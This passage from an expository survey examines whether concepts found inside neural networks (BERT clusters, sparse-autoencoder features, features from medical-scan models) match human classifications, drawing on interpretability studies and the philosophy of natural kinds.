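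To test whether the clusters affected the predictions, Yu and colleagues averaged the vectors in the most important cluster and subtracted this average from the sentence's summary vector in the last layer. For comparison, they also subtracted random vectors of the same length. The table shows the results for a RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removal | Predictions changed | Changed by random vectors |
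|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxic or harmless comment | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

The predictions clearly depended on what the subtraction removed, but that may not have been the cluster's particular theme. In the last layer, 95% of RoBERTa's clusters for reviews consisted almost entirely of sentences with the same sentiment, positive or negative, so subtracting the average of any such cluster would probably remove much of what the model uses to classify a sentence as positive or negative. Random vectors are also an easy comparison. In 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 4% of its length along any one direction, so subtracting it barely changes the few directions that matter. Subtracting the average of a different cluster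 with the same sentiment would be a harder test, because it would show whether the finer grouping makes a difference.

For the third task, Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several latent concepts. If so, removing concepts one at a time will make each look less important than it is.

### Predicting new facts

A causal test measures what a concept does inside the model. We can also judge a concept by what it predicts about things outside the model. On this view, a concept is better the more facts it predicts that were not used to form it. This is close to Gilmour's account of natural classification, but it does not count facts used to make the classification. For example, suppose a cluster contains lizard and crocodile. Predicting that neither has feathers would not count in the cluster's favor, because the trait table that produced it already recorded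 this, but predicting how their hearts develop would count.

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied a test of this kind to the records of 41,628 patients who had had abdominal CT scans. They used three trained models, which turn scans, radiologists' written reports and laboratory results into vectors. Their framework, also called Glyph, then works as follows:

1. Train an SAE on the vectors from each model. With 14,652 patients from Stanford's main hospital, this produced 4,285 features, of which 3,315 came from reports, 627 from laboratory results and 343 from scans.
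2. Test every feature against 141 diseases, asking whether patients with more of the feature were more likely to receive a first diagnosis one to four years after the scan.
3. Keep the features with at least one association that survives a strict correction for the number of tests.
4. Freeze the SAEs and test the same associations in patients who played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Have a language model describe each remaining feature, and check whether the description picks out the right patients in a new sample.

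The second step uses logistic regression. If $p$ is the probability of the disease and $c$ is the feature's activity, measured in standard deviations, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta c .$$

The quantity $e^{\beta}$ is the odds ratio. A value of 2 means that the odds of the disease double with each standard deviation. Because Holland and colleagues tested 604,185 pairs of features and diseases, they required a p-value below 0.05/604,185, or about 0.00000008. Among the pairs that met this threshold, 4,463 had an odds ratio above 1, and these involved 397 features. Holland and colleagues chose the features for what they predicted and tried to name them only afterwards, so a feature did not need a name to be included.

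Most of the associations held up in new patients, with 69.3% holding up among 3,667 other patients from the same hospital and 74.3% among 17,224 patients at a community hospital. At the Mayo Clinic, where too few patients had laboratory results, 54.7% of the associations from scans and reports held up. A feature for cirrhosis with swollen veins, for instance, predicted liver cancer in every group, with odds ratios from 1.64 to 2.55.

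Replication in other hospitals matters because success on one task is evidence about other cases only if it rules out explanations that would work equally well on that task but fail elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues make this point in reply to researchers who would judge interpretability purely by success on practical tasks. A feature that reflected one hospital's record-keeping habits might pass at Stanford but would probably fail at the Mayo Clinic.

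### Glyph against human categories

Holland and colleagues ran the same search with Phecodes, groups of diagnostic codes that researchers drew up by hand. On the internal test, 49.1% of the Phecode associations held up, compared with 69.3% for Glyph. At the community hospital, the figures were 63.9% for Phecodes and 74.3% for Glyph.

These percentages make the human categories look worse than they were. The Phecodes covered each patient's whole recorded medical history and initially gave 15,274 associations, 3.4 times as many as Glyph. About 7,500 of them held up on the internal test, against 3,095 for Glyph. The choice of the 141 diseases also favoured Glyph, because the three models' vectors predicted them especially well. In a smaller comparison, Holland and colleagues compared ten Glyph features for each of 21 outcomes with the corresponding Phecodes. Glyph's associations held up 64.8%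 of the time and the Phecodes' 54.8%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

Glyph did better against markers from medical research. An AI agent screened 342,647 papers on the 21 outcomes, and the team reconstructed 411 published markers in the hospital data. Associations for the ten best markers per outcome held up 41.2% of the time, compared with 64.8% for Glyph. Adding Glyph's ten features to all the published markers raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who will develop a disease above one who won't. The gain was largest for metabolic, blood and infectious diseases, and there was none for dementia. The features therefore contained some information that the published markers lacked, but they could not replace those markers.

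The imaging features bear most directly on the dispute over matching. The language model described them from the radiologists' reports, and for 52.5% of the high-risk features, its description could be used to sort new patients with at least 75% accuracy. The reports did not consistently document what the rest responded to, so a researcher who kept only features that matched the reports would have discarded nearly half. One of those, I76, predicted pneumonia and sepsis. When radiologists looked at the scans, they found severely swollen loops of bowel filled with fluid. Medicine already had words for this, and earlier research had linked blocked bowels to infection, but the reports had not consistently documented it.

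Another feature, I87, still has no good description. It predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, and 91 of those associations held up on the internal test. Holland and colleagues masked parts of 15 patients' scans and traced the feature to the liver, the spleen, nearby veins and the first part of the small intestine. It is more common in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but neither gallbladder removal nor known liver disease fully explains what it predicts. The researchers suggest that the scan model may have learned a sign of illness that doctors have not recognised.

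Prediction alone can make a concept seem better than it is, because a feature may predict a disease only because it occurs alongside something else that does. Fluid in the abdomen, which often results from cirrhosis, predicted 68 diseases. When Holland and colleagues adjusted for other features and for factors such as age and smoking, 54 of those associations disappeared. Across all features, 26.8% of the associations in the discovery group remained after adjustment. For I87, 52 of 96 remained, though an unmeasured factor could still explain them.

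Human taxonomies also remained part of the test. The 141 outcomes were Phecodes, so a feature could not be credited with predicting a disease that had no code, and an existing disease that was diagnosed late could look like a future one. The scan model had also learned partly from diagnostic codes, so its features were not entirely independent of such codes. But the codes in this test recorded what later happened to patients, and a feature did not have to correspond to any one of them, as it would in matching. I87 predicted diseases in all 11 groups in the study, so no single code would have matched it well.

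### Can anything pass a causal test?

Critics have shown that very different concepts can pass the same causal test. A concept is often spread over many neurons, so researchers need to know which combination of them to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the combination from examples. It rewrites each vector in new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates and converts the result back. The original method allows only linear changes of coordinates that rotate or reflect the space.

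In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without that limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm that solves it. Two of the assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some vector that produces it. A complicated enough function can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer and produce a vector that makes the network give that answer, so the network can pass the test without using the algorithm itself.

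They confirmed this on language models that had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is "Juana". With non-linear rewriting, models whose parameters were still random reached 100% accuracy on swaps, even though they couldn't do the task at all.

Linear rewriting mostly prevents this. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, it came close to a perfect score only after full training. But some information in networks does not seem to be encoded linearly, and they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The test therefore depends on an assumption about how models encode concepts, much as a phenetic tree depends on the choice of traits.

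Settling on the concept before testing it gives further protection. Yu and colleagues formed their clusters before they removed any, so no training could have adjusted a cluster to make it pass. It also helps to repeat the test on a randomised network for comparison, as Heap and colleagues recommend. Even with both precautions, two SAEs trained on the same model can find different features, and both sets might pass.

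### Routes the model does not use

An intervention can also change a model's output through a pathway that the model never otherwise uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three neurons. Neuron 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 is always 0, but if it were active, the output would rise by 2 for each unit of its activity. Neuron 3 copies the input and passes it to the output. For an input of 1, the activity is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For an input of 5, the activity is (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

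Suppose a researcher now swaps only the direction that combines neurons 1 and 2 equally. Their sum is 1 for the first input and 5 for the second, so the swap adds 4 to the sum, divided equally between them. The first input's activity becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works perfectly, so the researcher might conclude that the network stores its input in this direction. But it worked by activating neuron 2, which the network never uses. The researcher can expose the mistake by leaving out neuron 1, which can't affect the output, and swapping what remains. Neuron 2 is 0 for both inputs, so this swap changes nothing.

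Training a direction to have a large effect makes the problem worse. In this network, the most effective single direction would move the output by about 8.3, although replacing all three neurons moves it by only 4. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole when the others push the output the opposite way. In one small language model that judged film reviews, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire vector just before the output. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of this excess in the models they studied. They recommend reporting the effect of replacing the whole state alongside any learned effect. This check is useful but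 would miss the direction in the example above, which moved the output exactly as much as the whole did.

Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that common interventions often push activity away from anything the model produces naturally. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them, while others activate hidden pathways in the network. Adding a training term that keeps the altered activity closer to its natural range reduced the risk, but the two kinds of shift remain hard to tell apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so a detection method can't be checked against known answers. Confidence therefore has to come from agreement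 among several interventions that could fail in different ways.

### Use by the model and divisions in the world

Even a perfect causal test would show only that the model uses a concept. If BERT relied on its cluster of feminine roles, removing the cluster would change BERT's predictions, but that would not show that housekeeping is a female trait. Defenders of the causal standard can accept this, since explaining a model includes explaining its errors.

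The predictive test has the opposite limitation. Holland and colleagues did not alter the scan model's activity, so their results leave open whether the model relies on I87. This may not matter to a doctor, because a sign that reliably precedes disease is worth studying whether or not the model uses it. But the doctor still has to ask why the sign predicts disease. A pacemaker visible on a scan predicts later heart trouble mainly because surgeons implant pacemakers in people who already have heart rhythm problems. Holland and colleagues excluded such features from their comparison with the medical literature, and recognising them required medical knowledge.

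## Whether there is one correct set of concepts to find

If there is only one correct way to divide the world into kinds, a mismatch between a model's concepts and a human taxonomy means that at least one of them is wrong, but if there are many good ways, the mismatch may only reflect different uses for the concepts. Philosophers argued about whether there is only one way long before neural networks existed. Interpretability researchers can now add some evidence by training many models and comparing what each has learned.

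### Why learners might converge

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, expects different learners to converge on the same concepts, an idea he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but an engineer needs only its pressure to know how hard it will push on a piston. Wentworth's hypothesis is that the world is full of such summaries, that people already have words for many of them, and that a wide range of learners will find the same ones.

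Wentworth and David Lorell later made part of this precise. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of a system. One learner has a summary $\Lambda$ that accounts for everything the parts have in common, so for someone who knows $\Lambda$, the parts are independent. Another learner has a summary $\Lambda'$ that can be worked out from either part alone:

$$\Lambda'=f(X_1)=g(X_2).$$

Given $\Lambda$, $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are independent, yet they are always equal. That is possible only if neither varies, so $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. If both summaries have both properties, each determines the other, and the two learners have the same concept under different names. For two long runs of flips of the same bent coin, the coin's bias nearly has both properties. It accounts for what the runs have in common, and either run gives a good estimate of it.

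The proof applies only where such summaries exist, and it doesn't show how common they are. It also assumes the division into $X_1$ and $X_2$, so someone who doubts that there is one right way to divide up the world can question that choice.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a related prediction in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*: neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their reasons are that fewer representations will work when a network must perform more tasks, that larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, and that networks tend to favour simple solutions.

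They also prove convergence in an idealised world, which consists of separate events that each learner observes without losing any information. A learner that practises telling whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together in time ends up with vectors that satisfy

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}+c .$$

The fraction is how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance, and $c$ is a constant. If pictures and words are both complete records of the same events, these frequencies are the same for both, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only words will agree on how similar any two events are.

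Real pictures and words each leave information out. Huh and his co-authors ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they expect any agreement to be limited by the information that pictures and words share. Even perfect agreement would only be about which things are similar. To turn those similarities into a list of concepts, someone would still have to decide where one group ends and the next begins.

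### Why there might be many good classifications

The philosopher John Dupré thinks the world contains a great many real divisions, which cut across one another. When he set out this view, botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, with tulips. A cook has good reasons to separate onions and garlic from tulips, and neither the cook nor the botanist is making a mistake. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, argues that philosophers should study any kind together with the aims that lead people to refer to it, including ethical and political ones.

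Pluralists can still reject some groupings. On Richard Boyd's account, the members of a natural kind share most of a cluster of properties, none of which is required, and some mechanism keeps those properties together. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* applies this to medicine. The mechanism is what goes wrong in the body, and it explains why a disease's symptoms, likely course and response to treatment tend to go together. Matthew Slater drops the mechanism and requires only that the cluster be stable enough for some of the properties to reliably indicate the rest.

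Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* is closer to realism and describes the aim of scientific taxonomy as finding "classification schemes that conform to nature's own". But Khalidi also defends a causal account, on which a kind is a place in a network of causes where some properties regularly bring about others. This account allows more than one correct classification, because the causes that matter to ecologists are partly different from those that matter to geneticists.

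These accounts suggest different tests for a latent concept. On Slater's account, a researcher can use new data to check whether some of the members' properties predict the others. On Boyd's and Khalidi's, the researcher would also have to explain why they do.

### Counting shared properties

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that counting shared properties cannot show which things belong together, so similarity measured this way cannot identify a correct set of concepts without reference to purposes. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

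If a property is any way of separating the things that have it from the things that don't, there are exactly eight possible properties for three objects, such as a robin, a wren and a hammer.

| Objects that have the property | One way to express it |
|---|---|
| None | Is a planet |
| Robin | Is a robin |
| Wren | Is a wren |
| Hammer | Is a hammer |
| Robin and wren | Is a bird |
| Robin and hammer | Is not a wren |
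| Wren and hammer | Is not a robin |
| All three | Is a physical object |

The robin and the wren share two of these properties, since both are birds and both are physical objects. The robin and the hammer also share two, since both are physical objects and neither is a wren. So do the wren and the hammer. With $n$ objects, every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ properties. The robin and the wren are the most similar pair only if "is a bird" counts for more than "is not a wren".

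Counting only basic properties, and so excluding "is not a wren", does not solve the problem, because which properties are basic depends on the description one starts with. If the basic properties are being a bird and having a red breast, the wren and the hammer agree on one, since neither has a red breast, and the robin and the hammer agree on none. But one could replace "has a red breast" with a property that a thing has if it is either a red-breasted bird or neither red-breasted nor a bird. This loses no information, because anyone who knows whether a thing has the new property and whether it is a bird can work out whether it has a red breast. The robin and the hammer have the new property and the wren lacks it, so the robin and the hammer now agree on one property and the wren and the hammer on none.

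The theorem therefore shows that similarity always depends on weights, including the equal weights that the phenetic school gave to its chosen traits. It does not show that the weights are arbitrary. "Is a bird" deserves more weight than "is not a wren" because knowing that something is a bird helps one predict its bones, eggs and behaviour. In a language model, training to predict text supplies the weights.

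### Three reasonable demands on clustering

Once the weights have fixed the distances, a clustering algorithm still has to turn those distances into groups. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proposed three conditions that a good method might be expected to meet:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- **Richness.** For every possible way of grouping the items, some set of distances produces it.
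- **Consistency.** Moving items in the same cluster closer together, and items in different clusters further apart, leaves the clusters unchanged.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can satisfy richness, scale invariance and consistency together. Richness requires some set of distances to put the robin, the wren and the hammer in separate clusters. If equal distances of 3 do so, scale invariance requires equal distances of 1 to do so too. Consistency allows distances between items in different clusters to grow without changing the result. The three items must therefore stay separate when the distance from wren to hammer grows to 4 and the distance from robin to hammer grows to 5, even though the robin is still only 1 away from the wren. The same steps lead to any other set of distances, so the method could never put two items together, which contradicts richness.

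Giving up any one condition removes the problem. A method that returns a fixed number of clusters, such as the 1,000 in the BERT study, gives up richness because it can never return any other number. A method that stops merging once clusters are more than 2 centimetres apart gives up scale invariance because its result can change if every distance doubles.

Consistency is also less compelling than it looks. Suppose a cluster contains seabirds and songbirds, and the birds within each group move very close to one another while the two groups move only slightly closer together. Splitting the cluster would be sensible, but consistency forbids it. In 2008 Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman showed that similar conditions are compatible if they apply to a score for clustering quality rather than to the clustering method.

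Kleinberg's theorem shows that no clustering method can have a particular set of desirable properties all at once. It does not show that clustering is worthless or that the world lacks natural kinds. A realist can accept both theorems and hold that some weights, and some numbers of clusters, match the world better than others. But the realist then needs evidence for those choices from outside the algorithm.

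### Can clustering find natural kinds?

Two philosophers, David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg, argued about this in 2023. *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema, 2024) sets out the exchange and adds a third view. Watson claimed that we learn to identify natural kinds using clustering algorithms "or something very much like them". His view of kinds is pragmatic. One clustering of photographs might separate cats from dogs, a finer one might separate breeds, and each would be the right answer to a different question. Watson also denied that a natural kind is whatever an ideal clustering algorithm would find, because there may be kinds that no algorithm could compute.

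Sterkenburg objected that most of the work of finding natural kinds happens before the algorithm starts, when someone chooses the data and a measure of distance. The algorithm will find the natural kinds if, and only if, those choices already reflect them. Sterkenburg also objected that clustering comes with no guarantee of success. When an algorithm learns from labelled examples, researchers can count its errors on new examples, and there are theorems about how large the errors are likely to be. Clustering has no agreed measure of error, and Kleinberg's theorem suggests that no clustering method is ideal.

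In *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, Watson (2023) answered that choosing a distance is part of the method. Supervised learning also requires someone to choose which kind of error to minimise, and nobody concludes that the algorithm contributes nothing. Researchers can judge success by testing whether clusters are stable when the data is resampled and whether the clusters generalise to new data. Watson restated the claim more modestly, saying that clustering, or something like it, is essential to any effort to identify natural kinds.

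Mollema thinks Sterkenburg asks for too much, because an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists get closer to natural kinds, and whether it has done so is an empirical question. Mollema also thinks Watson is too optimistic about people. English speakers did not come to use the word "water" by sorting out samples of H₂O, and they still use it for liquids that contain much else. Everyday sorting may well resemble clustering, but it produces kinds that suit human experience, which need not be natural kinds. Matching a model's clusters with everyday words would then only compare one clustering with another. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, proposes that clustering only constructs clusters and that someone else has to identify them with kinds.

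Sterkenburg is right that there is no general guarantee, and Watson's tests do not provide one. A clustering of many traits would keep pairing the crocodile with the lizard no matter how often researchers resampled the traits. But the kind of test that Holland and colleagues applied to features from medical scans can support a particular cluster. Watson's example is cancer subtypes, which researchers can check by comparing how long patients in each cluster survive.

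### Telling groups apart

Supervised learning may not avoid these difficulties, even though one can measure how well a classifier does. Ward (2026), in *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, argues that a classifier's success is easily misread, and warns against conflating supervised classification with scientific classification. The paper examines a dispute among neuroscientists over whether there is such a thing as a male brain and a female brain. Ward traces the dispute mainly to different assumptions about what it takes to establish two types of brain; the neuroscientists disagree much less about the experimental results. Using cluster theories of kinds like Boyd's, Ward concludes that male and female brains are not natural kinds.

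A classifier can reliably tell two groups apart even when the groups support few of the inferences that make a kind useful. Suppose that two groups of brains differ by an average of 0.3 standard deviations on each of 100 independent measurements. A single measurement would put a brain in the right group about 56% of the time, barely better than chance, while a classifier that adds up all 100 would be right about 93% of the time. But knowing a brain's group would tell a scientist very little about any one of its measurements, and within each group no measurement would help to predict another.

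The same caution applies to probing classifiers. Even if a classifier can predict a label, the words with that label need not form a group in the model. Ward thinks some unsupervised methods, used carefully, might help identify natural kinds because they at least don't start from those labels.

### Repeating the search in one model

If an SAE finds the concepts a model really has, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting values. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in several layers of three language models. SAEs that use TopK were less stable than an older type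 that penalises the size of the activity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful breakdown of a model's activity, but not a complete and universal list of the features the model uses.

The concepts found also depend on the size of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE's features form a complete list of units that cannot be divided further. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some were new, so the smaller lists were incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the directions that represent the features of the first. Features of a large SAE were often combinations of features found in a smaller one. For example, "Byzantine emperor" might break down into "Byzantine" and "ruler". A larger SAE therefore adds missing concepts but also combines simpler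 ones, and no size gives the one correct list. One of their suggestions is to choose a size that suits the task, which is what a pluralist would advise.

The 30% figure makes the instability look more damaging than it is. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the model's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording or spelling. They also lay in regions of the model's activity that recurred across seeds. Similarly, one person can describe a journey in terms of north and east, and another in terms of north-east and north-west, and both sets of directions cover the same flat ground even though none of them coincide.

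A realist can take this as a partial success, since the more important features tend to reappear under new seeds. But where only the region is reproducible, it makes little sense to ask which individual feature in it is the right one. A human class might match a feature from one seed and nothing from the next, even though the model has not changed. Researchers who report a match should therefore check whether it holds with a new seed.

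### Comparing models that learn from pictures and from text

Agreement between two SAEs trained on the same model is evidence only about that model. The convergence hypotheses are about different learners, and some evidence from vision models supports them. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike. They also cite earlier research on "Rosetta neurons", single neurons that respond to the same patterns in a range of separately trained vision models.

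Their boldest evidence came from comparing vision models with language models. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the 10 images that the vision model placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the 10 captions that the language model placed nearest. If $V(i)$ and $L(i)$ are these two sets of neighbours for pair $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|V(i)\cap L(i)|}{k},$$

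where $n$ is 1,024 and $k$ is 10. Chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. The score was higher for better language models, but it reached only 0.16, and Huh and his co-authors leave open whether that is a lot or a little.

The trend might also have come from the way they measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined a common alternative score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities in two models at once. For models with many coordinates, CKA is well above zero even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to score well. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recalculated the best score many times, and noted the value $\tau$ that only about 5% of the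 shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If shuffled captions rarely score above 0.2, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

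Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned whether vision and language models agree even about neighbours. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they searched 15 million images instead of 1,024, the agreement score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable if the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. Vision and language models thus agree about broad categories but not about finer detail.

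One possible explanation is that captions leave out the detail. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, and it remained well below the agreement between two vision models. Models of the same type agreed about the finer detail, so it was not noise. Each type of model seems to arrange the detail in its own consistent way.

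Two studies from autumn 2026 complicate these conclusions. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier studies reached different conclusions largely because they tested for different degrees of agreement. Ranking all distances in the same order is a stricter test than having the same neighbours, because two models can have the same neighbours and still rank other distances differently. They also found that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into one of −0.85. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead, so they consider it an open question whether models are converging on the same distances. They attribute at least part of the fall in shared neighbours to testing at a finer scale, since the 10 nearest neighbours out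 of millions are much closer than the 10 nearest out of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues agree about the scale, but argue that models with the same representation would have to agree at fine scales as well.

Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend linking shared neighbours to ability on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that the trend depended on the captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between shared neighbours and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.66. With Wikipedia captions it was 0.46, and with short machine-written ones it was 0.26, which could be due to chance. There was no significant correlation with ability in mathematics. With the better captions, vision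 and language models scored above 0.3 for shared neighbours, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type. These tests again used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, so they support convergence on broad categories but do not resolve the disagreement about detail.

This result gives some support to both realists and pluralists. Learners with very different data come to group cars with cars. But most of the clusters in the BERT study are much finer than that, and vision and language models group things differently at that level.

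### Agreement that comes from shared text

Even strong agreement between models might have little to do with the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, while untrained models with random parameters averaged 0.864. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' design. They did not apply the correction that Gröger and colleagues recommend, which could make a considerable difference with thousands of coordinates and only 800 problems. But their comparison shows that a high score alone is not a sign of learning.

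They also found that models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830). If models became alike by representing reality correctly, one would expect them to be more alike on the problems they got right. Mathematics was an exception, perhaps because there are few ways to do a calculation correctly.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add a philosophical objection. Suppose the same activity occurs when a model sees a dog and when it sees a horse in poor light. The activity might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent dogs and badly lit horses. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Finding the same pattern of activity in a second model doesn't solve it, because the pattern is equally ambiguous there. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest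 of the model does with the activity, and finding that out again requires causal tests. Without such tests, they argue, convergence shows only that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

A more ordinary explanation for the similar structures in language models is that the models are trained on much the same text. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause of convergence. English text, for example, contains a lot about zodiac signs and the personalities that supposedly go with them. Any model that predicts such text well will probably learn to group Leo with confidence and Virgo with tidiness. Ten models might all learn the same twelve groups, and these would match a human taxonomy some two thousand years old, but this would not be evidence that people born in August are more confident.

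Suppose that a model learns 90% of the groupings that are prominent in its training text, whether or not they track a real division in the world. Two models trained separately on that text will both learn a given prominent grouping 81% of the time either way, so by Bayes' rule their agreement doesn't change the odds that the grouping is real. Agreement with a human taxonomy is no better evidence if the people who made the taxonomy got their categories from the same culture as the people who wrote the text.

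Shared purposes, like shared text, can lead models to form similar concepts. Language models all learn to predict what people write, so a pluralist would expect their concepts to converge. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for one narrow task might not converge, and that AI researchers may be steering their systems towards human ways of thinking. Convergence would count against pluralism only if it occurred among learners with different purposes.

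Comparing a vision model with a language model is therefore more informative than comparing two language models. A vision model trained on photographs without captions has not been trained on writing about the zodiac. If it and a language model both distinguish birds from hammers, the similarity probably comes at least partly from real differences between birds and hammers. The two models are still not fully independent, because people choose what to photograph. The comparison also can't test concepts that have no visible features, such as the personalities astrology assigns to zodiac signs. For those, researchers would need other evidence, such as the measured personalities of people born in different months.

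## What studies matching language-model clusters to human ontologies found

Most studies that match clusters in language models to human classifications examined BERT and other models from 2018 to 2020, which are far less capable than current ones. The share of clusters that matched ranged from under 4% to over 80%, depending on the study and the classification. Much of that range comes from how the researchers chose the layer, the human classes and the rule for counting a match.

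### Groups that a classifier invents

Probing needs labelled examples of every class, while plain clustering tends to pick up the largest differences between vectors, which often reflect only the identity of the word. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) tried a method between the two, called latent subclass learning. They trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a person, place, organisation, date and so on). The classifier had to divide its yes answers among 32 subclasses without being given labels for them.

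For a phrase with vector $x$, the classifier gives each subclass $i$ a score $W_i x$ and combines the scores:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid x)=\sigma\Bigl(\log\sum_{i=1}^{32}e^{W_i x}\Bigr).$$

One high subclass score is enough for the classifier to answer yes. If there were only three subclasses, with scores of 2, −1 and −3, the probability of a yes would be 0.89, nearly all of it due to the first. The classifier then assigns the phrase to the subclass with the highest score. Michael and his co-authors added two terms to the training objective because, without them, the classifier put nearly everything into about three subclasses. One term rewarded using many subclasses overall, and the other rewarded assigning each phrase to a single subclass with high confidence.

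They then compared the subclasses with human labels, using an F1 score that averages purity and coverage over individual phrases. For named entities, BERT and an older model called ELMo both scored 0.50. Putting every phrase in one group would score 0.23, and a classifier trained on the human labels scored 0.87. Scores varied widely between classes. ELMo's subclasses recovered the class of persons well (0.81), while BERT's mixed people with places and nationalities (0.48) but did better on dates (0.70). Neither model separated out events, laws or languages, with scores of 0.03 or less.

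Some of the groupings cut across the human labels. The labels separate cardinal numbers such as "three" from ordinals such as "third", but both models grouped numbers up to about seven with the ordinals and put larger numbers elsewhere. They also divided semantic roles, the parts that phrases play in an event, about twice as finely as the human scheme does. This is reasonable, because some of that scheme's numbered roles mean different things with different verbs.

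Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity and low power. Recovering a class is strong evidence that it is in the vectors, because the classifier had no labels for it, but a class that fails to appear may still be there. The human labels had some influence, since the researchers used agreement with them to set the weights of the two extra terms. The yes-or-no question also affects which groupings the classifier finds. Training it to spot named entities does not push it toward a grouping that mixes entities with other phrases.

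### A thousand clusters in BERT

Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's vectors and compared the 1,000 clusters from its last layer with ten ways of classifying words. They counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster had the same label.

| Classification | Clusters matched, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| Supertags (how a word combines with its neighbours) | 87 |
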